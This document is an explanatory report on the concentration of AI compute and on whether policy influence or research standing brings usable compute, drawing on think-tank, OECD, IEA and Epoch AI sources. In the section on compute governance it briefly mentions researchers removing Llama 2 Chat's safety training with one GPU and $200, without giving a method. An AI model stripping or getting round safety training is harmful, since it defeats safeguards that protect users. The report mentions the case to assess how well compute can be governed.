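# Concentration of AI compute, and whether policy influence and research standing bring access to it

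## What compute, influence and usable infrastructure mean

AI compute is the processing capacity used to build and run AI models. Most of it consists of specialised chips in data centres. A few companies hold most of those chips, and two countries, the United States and China, dominate the field. Many governments, institutes and universities help to shape AI policy or do well-regarded AI research but have very little hardware. Whether their policy role or research record brings them hardware matters to a ministry weighing the cost of hosting an AI summit, or to a university choosing between buying chips and applying for a share of someone else's. The answer depends heavily on what "having compute" means, since a country can host a large data centre but have no chips that its own scientists can use.

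### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Building and using the model both require multiplying and adding enormous quantities of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many of these calculations at once, so it suits the work far better than an ordinary processor. Google's TPU does the same job, and both are called AI accelerators. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed.

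In training, the developer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts its weights. The most compute-intensive part, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single answer needs little compute, but models produce a great many answers, and newer "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before they reply. The International Energy Agency (IEA), quoted in the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*, judged in 2026 that the balance of AI energy use had "already shifted decisively from training to inference". So a country that doesn't aim to train a leading model still needs its own compute or access to someone else's.

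Training and inference make different demands on a site. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), written in a personal capacity by an engineer at the network-equipment maker Ciena, describes training as thousands of chips working as one machine. The chips must keep exchanging results, and a slow connection holds up all of them, so a training run needs a place with the power, cooling and network to support it. Inference is easier to spread out because an operator can put copies of a model in many cities, preferably near the users. Ten thousand chips scattered over ten cities may therefore run a chatbot very well but be poorly suited to training a large model. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that methods for training across several data centres have reduced many projects' dependence on one big site.

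AI chips need power, cooling and skilled staff to be usable. A conventional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW) of power, while a large AI centre can exceed 100 MW, which the IEA equates to the annual electricity use of 100,000 households. Nearly all that electricity turns into heat. Cruzes writes that air alone can no longer cool a rack of servers once it draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts. The operator then has to use liquid cooling, so a water permit may limit a computing project. Participants in a US meeting on shared research computing, recorded in *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting* (2025), reported a clear need for more skilled staff to support such systems. Economists call such inputs complements because a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest input limits how much computing can be done.

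### Hosting, owning, renting and legal power

A GPU might sit in a data centre in Portugal, while an American company owns it and a Brazilian start-up rents it by the hour. Each of the three countries gets something different from its relation to the chip.

Portugal hosts the chip. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* lists several reasons why location matters. A host can gain construction work, investment and faster service for nearby users, and it can apply its own law to what happens in the building. But hosting doesn't in itself give a Portuguese laboratory any time on the chip.

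The American company, as owner, decides who uses the chip, at what price and for how long. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) treats ownership separately from location. It assesses a country's "compute sovereignty" by how much compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms that supply the chips. A country can do well on one count and badly on the others. Often a separate company, the operator, runs the site day to day without necessarily owning it.

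The start-up rents compute, which spares it from financing a building and is the sensible choice for many users, but it gives up control. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that users who move data to the cloud no longer control where the provider stores it or how the provider processes it. Renters can also end up competing with their provider for capacity. The Next Web reported that Microsoft, short of compute in 2026, had to choose between serving its Azure cloud customers and serving its own products. Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" packages that promise more domestic control, and some deliver it, but researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, found that these offers often change the form of a customer's dependence without ending it.

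*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out two principles of international law under which a state can claim legal power over compute. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, which gives Portugal a claim. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, which gives the United States a claim through the company. Neither claim amounts to control, because a government's ability to read the data or switch off a customer depends on its means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and treaties with the other state.

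Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. These figures are rough. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, used investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Even so, the US share is large enough that a data centre's location is poor evidence of who controls it.

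### Influence, and what to keep apart from it

In this report, "influence" covers only two things, policy seats and research standing, both of which an outsider can observe. A policy seat is a formal role in discussing or making AI rules, such as membership of an expert panel, the presidency of a summit or a part in treaty negotiations. The advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a typical example. Its members are publicly listed and include nominees from more than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Research standing is recognised scientific strength, as shown by publications, citations, leading researchers and peer-reviewed awards. Researchers can have high standing but little access to hardware. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85%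 had no budget for cloud computing.

Influence could also be defined more broadly, as structural power. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, borrows this idea from the political economist Susan Strange. It means the capacity to shape the conditions under which everyone else acts, as opposed to winning particular decisions. In AI, Herrera places that power partly in the control of finance, infrastructure and supply chains. The idea is useful, but if owning compute already counts as influence, the two go together by definition, and this report couldn't test whether influence brings access to compute.

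The definition also needs to exclude money, energy supply and military alliances, because each can bring compute to a country with no policy seat. A rich state can buy chips. A country with spare electricity and quick grid connections attracts developers who lack both, and a close ally of the United States may find it easier to get permission to import advanced chips. But the same countries often have policy seats too. Suppose a government chairs an AI summit and a cloud company announces a data centre there six months later. If the country also has cheap hydropower, the summit may have had nothing to do with the announcement. "Conversion", the step from influence to compute, therefore refers only to usable compute that would not have come without that influence. This standard is hard to meet because nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened. The best available evidence is usually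 a comparison with similar countries or institutions that lacked the seat or the standing.

### From announcement to use

Seven steps separate a promise of compute from a scientist running a program: announcement, finance, permits and power, chip delivery, operation, allocation to users, and actual use. The steps overlap, and developers often order chips before the power is certain. A project can shrink or fail at any step.

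Announcing a datacenter costs a developer almost nothing. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes developers who publicise projects based on preliminary power estimates, often without financing, grid studies or equipment orders. One such project, Data City, was planned as a 5-gigawatt (GW, or 5,000 MW) campus with 300 MW running in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress.

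Data centres have become too expensive for even the largest companies to fund from their own balance sheets, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Builders therefore depend on lenders and investors, whose mood can change quickly. In October 2026, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 23.6% in a week, according to *Disruption to US AI data centre construction grows* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean summary of Financial Times reporting. The same article raises the possibility that the AI developer Anthropic could end a $45 billion contract with the British firm Nscale if Nscale fails to fund its West Virginia site or misses the delivery date.

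A funded project still needs permission and electricity. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, in a state whose record peak demand is about 85 GW, so most of those requests cannot lead to a connection any time soon. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local opposition stopped 16 US projects, worth an estimated $64 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. Large companies face these obstacles too. Oracle's campus in New Mexico needed a new gas pipeline, but the state's land office denied the pipeline a route across state land, and Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power to 2029. Jeong reports that Oracle warned its partners in September of a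 possible power delay but is keeping to its own earlier schedule.

Export rules or shortages can delay chips. The IEA expects high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to stay scarce through at least the end of 2027. Chips can also arrive before there is power to run them. In autumn 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because Microsoft lacked buildings with power, TechRadar reported. A year later Amazon was allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month, some of it for sites without electricity, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) puts the value of the idle stock at $5 billion.

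Data centres start operating gradually, as companies fill a hall with servers over months. The cloud company Nebius was due to have 100 MW at its New Jersey site by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW energised in mid-December. Sites also lose capacity once they are running. Nvidia says that as little as 60% of a data centre's power goes to AI work and that failures and restarts waste 10% (Cawley, 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*). Nvidia sees many of these sites, but it is hardly a neutral source because it sells equipment to them.

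Someone then decides who gets time on the machines. The owner may keep all of it, sell it abroad, or set some aside for universities because a contract or subsidy requires it. Press coverage skips this step more often than any other, though it may matter most to a local researcher.

Even computing time that users have been promised can go to waste. The head of Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, argued in Outlook Business that GPUs stay underused where teams lack prepared data, software and monitoring. Yotta has a commercial interest in that argument, but participants at the American research-computing meeting made a similar point from the users' side, saying that researchers often don't know what is available to them and that the application portals are awkward. Commercial chips may also stand idle for much of the day. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system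 stress* (2026) models inference chips as typically busy 20 to 40% of the time, though that range is assumed, not measured.

Most published figures cover only one of these steps. Press releases record announcements, and counts of chips sold record deliveries, including chips still in warehouses. The OECD's survey of cloud regions (clusters of data centres that providers offer as single locations) shows which kinds of chip customers can rent in a country, but not how many chips there are.

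Mixing the steps has already caused one public dispute. Early in 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate counted at least 16 GW of data-centre capacity planned for that year worldwide, of which only 5 GW was under construction, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that half of the projects could be late. Latitude Media (2026) added that a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed how they would get power. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that their forecast for the largest North American builders had moved by about 1% in six months, because they had never counted the speculative projects. They also consider Sightline's construction figure far too low, which outsiders cannot easily check because SemiAnalysis sells its data. Much of the disagreement arises because Sightline started from announcements, while Knuhtsen and colleagues started from sites with land,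 equipment and grid agreements. A government trying to attract an inexperienced developer should probably expect results closer to Sightline's.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are made up. A government with seats on several AI panels announces a 100 MW data centre, which a foreign company will build and own. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the full project would hold 50,000 chips.

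| Step | Capacity left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 100 MW | The minister and the company sign a memorandum |
| Finance | 60 MW | Lenders pay for the first phase only |
| Permits and power | 40 MW | The grid can supply no more until a new substation opens |
| Chip delivery | 30 MW | A memory shortage holds up a quarter of the chips |
| Operation | 25 MW | Faults and unfilled engineering posts keep some racks off |
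| Allocation | 2 MW | The company has sold the other 23 MW to banks and foreign firms |
| Actual use | 1 MW | Local researchers keep their chips busy half the time |

The minister can correctly speak of 50,000 chips, and a trade journal of 15,000 delivered, while the country's researchers get the equivalent of 500 running around the clock. Those 500 are not trivial, since they would give 125 academics four GPUs each, the level of the typical respondent in the 2024 survey. Compute is *usable* only if the chips are running, staff look after them, and the user can plan around the terms of access, so whether the 500 qualify also depends on the contract. A laboratory cannot safely plan a three-year project if the company may take the 2 MW back at a month's notice.

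Because the losses multiply, doubling the share kept at the allocation step has the same effect as doubling it at any earlier step. Raising the researchers' allotment from 2 MW to 4 MW would help them as much as doubling the entire project with every other proportion unchanged, and it would need no new substation. The government's panel seats led to the 500 chips only if, without those seats, the company would not have come or would not have set anything aside for researchers.

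## Four views of how compute and influence are related

Whether policy influence or research standing brings access to chips depends on what makes the owners of chips listen to other people. Writers on AI policy hold four main views. Some think that whoever owns the machines makes the rules, so influence without hardware is worth little. Others think that a country can trade what it has, such as minerals, electricity or a vote, for computing capacity. Many policy institutes consider secure access more important than ownership. Some researchers on AI regulation see an advantage in having few owners, because a government then has few companies to watch. The same writer often holds two of these views, and much of the disagreement rests on a few premises.

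### Owners set the rules

South Africa has campaigned for a bigger part in writing AI rules, notably during its 2025 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies. In SAIIA's *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, a 2026 op-ed on the website of the South African Institute of International Affairs, the author doubts that the campaign can get far while the country has so little hardware. (The views are the author's own, not the institute's.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

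1. AI systems run on physical machines, and a few countries and companies own most of them.
2. An owner can set prices, decide what may run, and cut a user off.
3. Nobody without such machines can make the owner act differently.
4. So countries without machines may write rules, but they will live under the owners' terms.

The author calls the sovereignty of such countries "rented", even if their laws are valid. Brazil has a strong data protection law and India requires companies to store data locally, yet both rely on American platforms for processing power. In July 2026, 29 countries, including South Africa, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese-initiated body in Shanghai, and more than 80 had earlier endorsed a summit declaration in favour of wider access to compute. The author grants that these diplomatic efforts made room for alternative rules,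 but writes that "none has added a chip fabricator or a megawatt". Free models do not solve the problem either. Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and although Washington cannot switch off a copy that Malaysia has downloaded, Malaysia still needs chips to run it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly expects the nation that leads in deploying compute worldwide to gain leverage over the rules for its use, and it wants that nation to be the United States (CNAS, 2025). A critic and an advocate of American dominance agree on this, but both have reasons to stress hardware, since the SAIIA author wants development-bank money for shared compute and CNAS wants American compute to spread abroad.

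Both could now cite the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) reports that the company had ninety minutes' notice. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings. The EU's detailed AI law and very large market did not keep the models available to Europeans.

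Yet Anthropic had to stop serving its customers, including Americans, because it is an American company and the US government has legal power over it. Authority therefore lay with the government that had jurisdiction over the owner, which makes ownership harder for other countries to achieve than it sounds. Data & Society's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World* points out that a state may own a data centre yet rely on a foreign firm for updates. Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots and industry and has 44 companies and organisations as investors, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings considers the project exposed to US jurisdiction because of those chips.

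Washington may also try to influence which rule-making bodies other countries join. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a US statement on AI. Under the draft, a country that signed Pax Silica, a US-led pact on AI supply chains, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Brookings thinks the immediate target is the Shanghai organisation. The draft is undated and Reuters could not determine whether it would be sent, but it describes the kind of power that worries the SAIIA author.

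The argument depends on the premise that nobody without machines can make an owner act differently. The author states it without qualification: "Rule-writing authority accrues only to those who own what the system needs." This is probably false. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, on whom García-Herrero and Dutta draw, describes the "Brussels effect", in which global firms often follow EU rules everywhere because that costs less than making separate products for separate markets. Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave, though it calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The EU's record and the events of June would both fit a weaker premise, that outsiders can constrain an owner for as long as the owner and its government would rather comply than leave. This is much easier to defend, but accepting it means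 conceding that something other than hardware can change how an owner acts.

### Influence can be traded for compute

Adams (2026), a South African AI law researcher, argues in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* that the same country has a strong bargaining position it is not using. Adams assumes that companies building AI depend on things they do not own, including minerals, electricity, customers and permission to build, some of which governments control. Adams also assumes that a company will accept conditions to get what it needs, provided the government names them first. If both assumptions hold, a government can bargain for more compute, or compute on better terms, than the market would have given it.

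South Africa has about 88% of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals, which parts of the chip and data-centre supply chains use. It also has Africa's largest data-centre market, valued at $2.16 billion in 2024, and plenty of sun for solar power. Microsoft and Huawei are competing for business there. Microsoft plans to spend 5.4 billion rand (about $300 million) in the country by the end of 2027. Huawei, which already runs three data centres there, offers African companies its cloud services together with DeepSeek's models, reportedly for over 90% less than competitors in some cases.

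In return, Adams wants the government to set minimum terms for any foreign compute investment above 500 million rand, including guarantees about data and technology transfer. Cloud companies would also have to keep records of how customers use their infrastructure, check that customers meet safety standards, and restrict those who don't. None of these measures directly gives a South African laboratory computing time. But a government could use the same bargaining power to demand that each data centre reserve some capacity for local users. In the invented 100 MW project, that would mean raising the researchers' share from 2 MW to 4 MW.

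Adams fears that the chance to get better terms will pass, because every data centre built on ordinary commercial terms makes them harder to ask for. But the host might gain leverage after construction, since a company that has spent $300 million on buildings cannot move them. However, chips age within a few years, and a company that dislikes its new terms can stop replacing them. South Africa has lost time in any case. SAIIA reports that the communications minister withdrew the draft policy the same month because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated.

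The outcome depends on whether the company, or its government, needs the asset more than the country needs the deal. *Challenges to Chokepoints* examines a similar premise in about the most favourable case available, that of the Dutch company ASML. Dylan, who wrote the paper and previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the company. ASML makes all the world's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, and dominates the market for the most advanced machines of the previous type. Between 2022 and 2024 the United States pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of these older machines to China.

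The Dutch gave way, and Dylan concludes from the interviews that they would not have acted on that timetable without American pressure. The Americans held back for a time from their strongest measure, which extends US export controls to foreign goods that contain or depend on American technology. One official called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and no former US official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML's most advanced machines need a light source from San Diego and chips designed by American companies, so a fight would probably have hurt the Netherlands more. Dylan infers that a middle power (a country of some weight that is not a superpower) has real leverage only if the stronger country cannot easily replace the asset, losing it would hurt the stronger country more than the weaker one, and the weaker country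 can withstand retaliation, including in areas such as finance and security.

Adams's case differs slightly because South Africa would be selling something companies want, which doesn't require threatening anyone, whereas the Dutch were resisting a demand. Still, the platinum argument is incomplete by Dylan's conditions. Adams gives South Africa's share of world reserves, but not how long chipmakers could manage without its metal or what an interruption would cost South African mines.

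A powerful state can also bargain over many things at once. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites a model by Clayton and colleagues in which a dominant state extracts concessions by coordinating its threats across economic relationships. This already happens to some extent. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, the Trump administration has linked access to American AI technology to unrelated trade demands. A country with one good asset may need partners, and the Bennett School (2026) at the University of Cambridge has announced a project on how middle powers could combine their different bargaining levers.

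In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House argues that energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, and may give middle powers more leverage than metals or any other ingredient. It mentions the Gulf states' cheap fuel and the cool climates of Canada, Finland and Sweden. Countries short of power lack this leverage. Kenya put a billion-dollar data centre project on hold in May 2026, SAIIA reports, because it alone would have needed a third of the country's generating capacity.

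In at least one such deal, the United Arab Emirates secured access to American compute by accepting export controls and limits on its collaboration with China, as Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute. But the Emirates had energy, money and political alignment to offer. None of these is a policy seat or research standing, so the deal would not count as conversion. Countries with valuable assets could benefit from bargaining even if a seat on an expert panel had no bargaining value.

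The argument that countries can use a seat or a vote to gain access to compute is less developed. Okolo and Raji (2026) come close to making it in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. They write about economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania, and describe a loop in which states and companies with more resources gain more control over AI governance, which then protects their lead. In principle, the loop could also work the other way. Countries with real decision-making power could write technical standards that suit places with poor internet connections and press richer countries to share resources. Okolo and Raji therefore want rotating leadership in international forums, regional governance hubs in cities such as Nairobi and Jakarta, and new sources of funding, including bonds to pay for AI research.

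They don't claim that a seat by itself brings a data centre, and it is hard to explain how one would lead to the other. A vote in a forum can help a country get chips only if the forum controls chips or money, or if someone who does control them wants the vote. The draft State Department letter suggests that Washington cares which organisations other countries join, so a country may be able to get something in return for its signature, although the draft contained a warning and made no offer.

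### Secure access is enough

A country that cannot own much compute and has little to trade for it may not need to own or trade much. In the foreword to the paper by Song and colleagues, Tony Blair urges leaders to "resist the urge to own every model and data centre" and to secure access to the best systems instead. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks middle powers are extremely unlikely to develop frontier AI and recommends that they negotiate import deals. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants countries to navigate dependence and exercise influence "without requiring full control". In an earlier report, Brookings (2026) calls its version "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on at each layer, spreads its purchases among suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them.

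All of them distinguish between depending on a supplier and being unable to leave one. García-Herrero and Dutta, writing for the Portulans Institute in Washington, develop this distinction in the most detail. They start from what they call the N-2 problem. Of the world's N states, only the United States and China can come close to building every layer of AI themselves, and the other N − 2 depend on one or both. These states can afford to write rules but not to build everything, and their supplier can still withdraw. García-Herrero and Dutta therefore propose "programmable sovereignty", which they define as governance backed by a deliberately small amount of hardware, above all pooled compute, that is enough to make a state's rules credible and its dependence reversible. They compare the hardware to a spare wheel, which only has to get the car to the next exit.

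A small reserve system could be useful even if nobody ever switches it on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would lose 100 a month without its foreign supplier, and that the supplier's government demands a concession worth 60 a month. The country gives in. If a reserve could keep the hospitals, courts and tax offices running, the loss would be only 40. The country could then refuse, and a foreign government that expects a refusal has less reason to make the demand. García-Herrero and Dutta claim only this much for a reserve, and they call it reversibility as opposed to immunity.

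Pooled compute is one of seven mechanisms in their scheme, and the other six are forms of governance. For instance, a state might require that sensitive health or tax records go only to models on trusted machines, or it might test models independently before public bodies use them. Several states could also require common standards for access to their combined market.

García-Herrero and Dutta propose that a coalition combine its members' strengths, since no state outside the two leaders has all the pieces, much as France, Britain, Germany and Spain each built part of an Airbus. The EU would bring rules and a large market, Taiwan chip fabrication, South Korea memory chips, Japan its arrangements for cross-border data, and India its experience with digital public services. In their scorecards, the EU gets the top rating on five of seven governance measures but one of the two lowest ratings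 on nine of eleven layers of production. Taiwan leads the world in chip fabrication but rates lowest on every governance measure. García-Herrero and Dutta admit that Airbus was unusually successful for such a venture. They also leave open what would stop a member from keeping its compute to itself once it had enough.

The proposal depends on whether the reserve would work when a country needed it. One difficulty is size. A shared reserve can be smaller than separate ones if members need it at different times. Suppose six countries each have essential work that needs 100 chips. If a cut-off never affected more than two of them at once, a pool of 200 chips would protect all six. But the June 2026 order, which García-Herrero and Dutta use to justify pooling, applied to all foreigners, so it would have affected every member on the same day. Against a cut-off like that, the pool would need 600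 chips, as many as six separate reserves, and would save money only on staff, buildings and purchasing.

The reserve would also run on foreign chips. Dylan notes that a country which brings compute onshore swaps dependence on access to AI for dependence on hardware and maintenance. This is probably still an improvement, because a foreign government can close a cloud account much faster than it can disable an installed machine. But without spare parts and replacements the machines would gradually fail, so the reserve would give the country months or years rather than permanent independence, which may be enough for a backup.

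Using AI requires access to a model as well as chips. Europeans lost access to two models in June, and extra data centres would not have restored it. The obvious substitute is an open model, whose weights anyone can download and keep. But Lawfare warns that the best open models usually lag a generation behind, and that American and Chinese laboratories may stop releasing them. SAIIA reports that Chinese firms have already begun to hold back their best systems. How much access is enough depends on the task. An older model will still sort tax returns, but it may be much less useful against an attacker who has a newer one. Blair's foreword describes failing to use the best systems as itself one of the greatest threats to sovereignty.

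### Few owners make governing easier

Concentration of compute may help whoever has to regulate AI, though it looks bad for countries without compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper's 19 authors, some at OpenAI and others at universities and research institutes, disagree about which policies would be wise. Their main claim is that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, and they give four reasons.

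Large amounts of compute are *detectable*. Eight H100 chips in a standard system draw 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. Compute is also *excludable*, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. And a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. By contrast, people can copy published algorithms and leaked models at almost no cost.

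Compute is *quantifiable*, so a regulator can calculate how much training a group of chips can do, whereas nobody can do a similar calculation for a team of talented engineers. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for models. Suppose that each of the 20,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible figure for an H100. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach the threshold after 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. A regulator who knows only the number and type of chips can therefore work out that this cluster could not reach the threshold in a month.

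Finally, compute has a *concentrated supply chain*. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, ASML was the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. New suppliers could not easily enter the market, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

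A government could use these properties to see what developers are doing, for example by making cloud companies report large training runs. It could also change who gets compute, and Sastry and colleagues mention spreading AI development more widely within and between countries as one option. It could enforce rules by refusing compute to a developer who breaks them, or by requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run starts. The argument is that the most capable AI needs a great deal of compute, that a few firms control this compute, and that a public authority can make those firms report, share or withhold it. The authority can then govern advanced AI development through those firms, instead of dealing with everyone who writes code.

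Sastry and colleagues warn of several risks from more government control over compute. It would concentrate power over an increasingly important resource. Powerful groups, including corporations, might use the state for their own ends, and authoritarian governments might entrench themselves. Reporting rules could expose private data and trade secrets, and a remote off switch in a chip would be a target for hackers. The paper recommends leaving consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls periodically, and adding legal safeguards.

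The technical premise, that advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, may also weaken with time. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Some harmful uses need almost none. Researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with one GPU and $200, for example. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes methods for training across many smaller sites, which would make projects harder to spot. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models in any year are still likely to need the most compute. A regulator could therefore keep monitoring those models, while older abilities spread beyond its reach.

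The argument depends more on the political premise that a public authority can make the few owners comply. This may be true in the United States but not in Kenya or Brazil. To exclude a user, someone must possess the chip or have power over whoever does, so a state with neither has to persuade another state or company to act. The argument therefore doesn't support García-Herrero and Dutta's reading of the paper as showing that even states that own no compute can govern it. The premise could also fail in the owners' home country if they came to direct their regulator. Having few owners would then make matters worse, because a small group can coordinate its lobbying more easily than a large one.

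### Which views are compatible

Like Sastry and colleagues, the SAIIA author starts from the compute owner's ability to shut others out. Sastry and colleagues hope that a public authority will direct this power, but the SAIIA author writes from a country whose government has no such authority over the owners. Both can be right, since the same power may be useful to an American regulator and still be the main worry for a South African ministry.

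Bargaining and secure access also complement each other. A country with a reserve loses less if talks break down, so it can ask for more, and it can use the bargain to pay for the reserve. Brookings wants middle powers to combine capacity, portability and bargaining power for much the same reason. Even the SAIIA author ends by recommending that African countries pool compute regionally and negotiate better access, and hopes that the BRICS countries will bargain collectively. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that countries with little hardware can gain something by negotiating, so it fits only the weaker premise, that outsiders can sometimes influence an owner.

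A less obvious conflict is that secure access makes AI harder to govern. Nobody abroad can switch off a model downloaded to a locally owned machine, which protects a small country but hinders regulators trying to stop dangerous uses. The conflict is smaller when few chips are involved. Sastry and colleagues want to exempt small-scale computing, so they would not object to a few hundred chips for hospitals and courts. But if a coalition had enough chips to train frontier models, any safety agreement would need its consent too.

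Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts, and those facts may differ between a market as large as the EU and a small country with little to sell.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do a few companies control most usable compute? | Owners can dictate terms, and regulators have few firms to watch | Both arguments lose their starting point |
| Do countries with policy seats get usable compute that similar countries without seats do not? | A seat can be traded for compute | Energy, money and alliances do the work |
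| Does research standing bring GPU time that would not otherwise have come? | Reputation can stand in for ownership, at least for some scientists | Researchers need a budget or an employer with chips |
| Can users keep essential work going when a supplier cuts them off? | Secure access may be enough | Renting leaves them at the owner's mercy |
| Have governments with little compute changed what owners do? | Authority does not require ownership | The SAIIA author is largely right |

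## How much AI compute the largest companies own and use

No company publishes a full list of the AI chips it owns. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute, which bases them on company accounts, analysts' reports and observations of large data centres. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. But other companies use much of that compute. OpenAI may have had access to more compute in December 2025 than any other AI developer, though it owned almost none. Whether a few companies control most usable compute therefore depends on whether control means owning chips or using them.

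### How to count chips that nobody reports

In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI first estimates roughly how many chips were sold by dividing chip makers' reported revenue by typical prices from the press and industry analysts. For July to September 2024, it estimated that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100s and closely related H200s, worth nearly $20 billion at an assumed $25,000 each.

The next step is to work out who bought the chips. In most recent quarters, Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one buys. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated the split. Epoch AI uses their figures to put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's total 2024 revenue at 19%, or about 21% of data-centre revenue, assuming Microsoft doesn't buy gaming chips. Epoch AI checks such shares against the companies'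 capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025. That seemed implausible during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

Large buyers also get discounts, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If they buy half of all chips and pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price, while they pay 90%. They therefore get 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, times as many chips as their spending would buy at the average price.

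Other chips are easier to assign. Through 2025 Google and Amazon kept the AI chips they designed, so the institute assigns each company all of its own. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. For xAI, a developer that SpaceX has since bought and renamed SpaceXAI, it relies on estimates of what was running at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. For the cloud company CoreWeave, it uses filings that give power capacity and, for some years, the number of chips.

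Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (calculations on numbers stored in a low-precision form) by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By contrast, the roughly 358,000 small TPU v5e chips that Google received in the third quarter of 2024 count as only 71,000.

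Nearly every number so far is uncertain, so the institute runs a simulation that draws a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the holdings, and repeats this many times (10,000 for CoreWeave). The headline figure is the middle result, and the published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For Google's TPUs, the middle result is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million. An overestimate of Nvidia's total sales would inflate two companies' figures at once, so their ranking can be more certain than the amounts, even when their ranges overlap.

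### Where the estimates may be wrong

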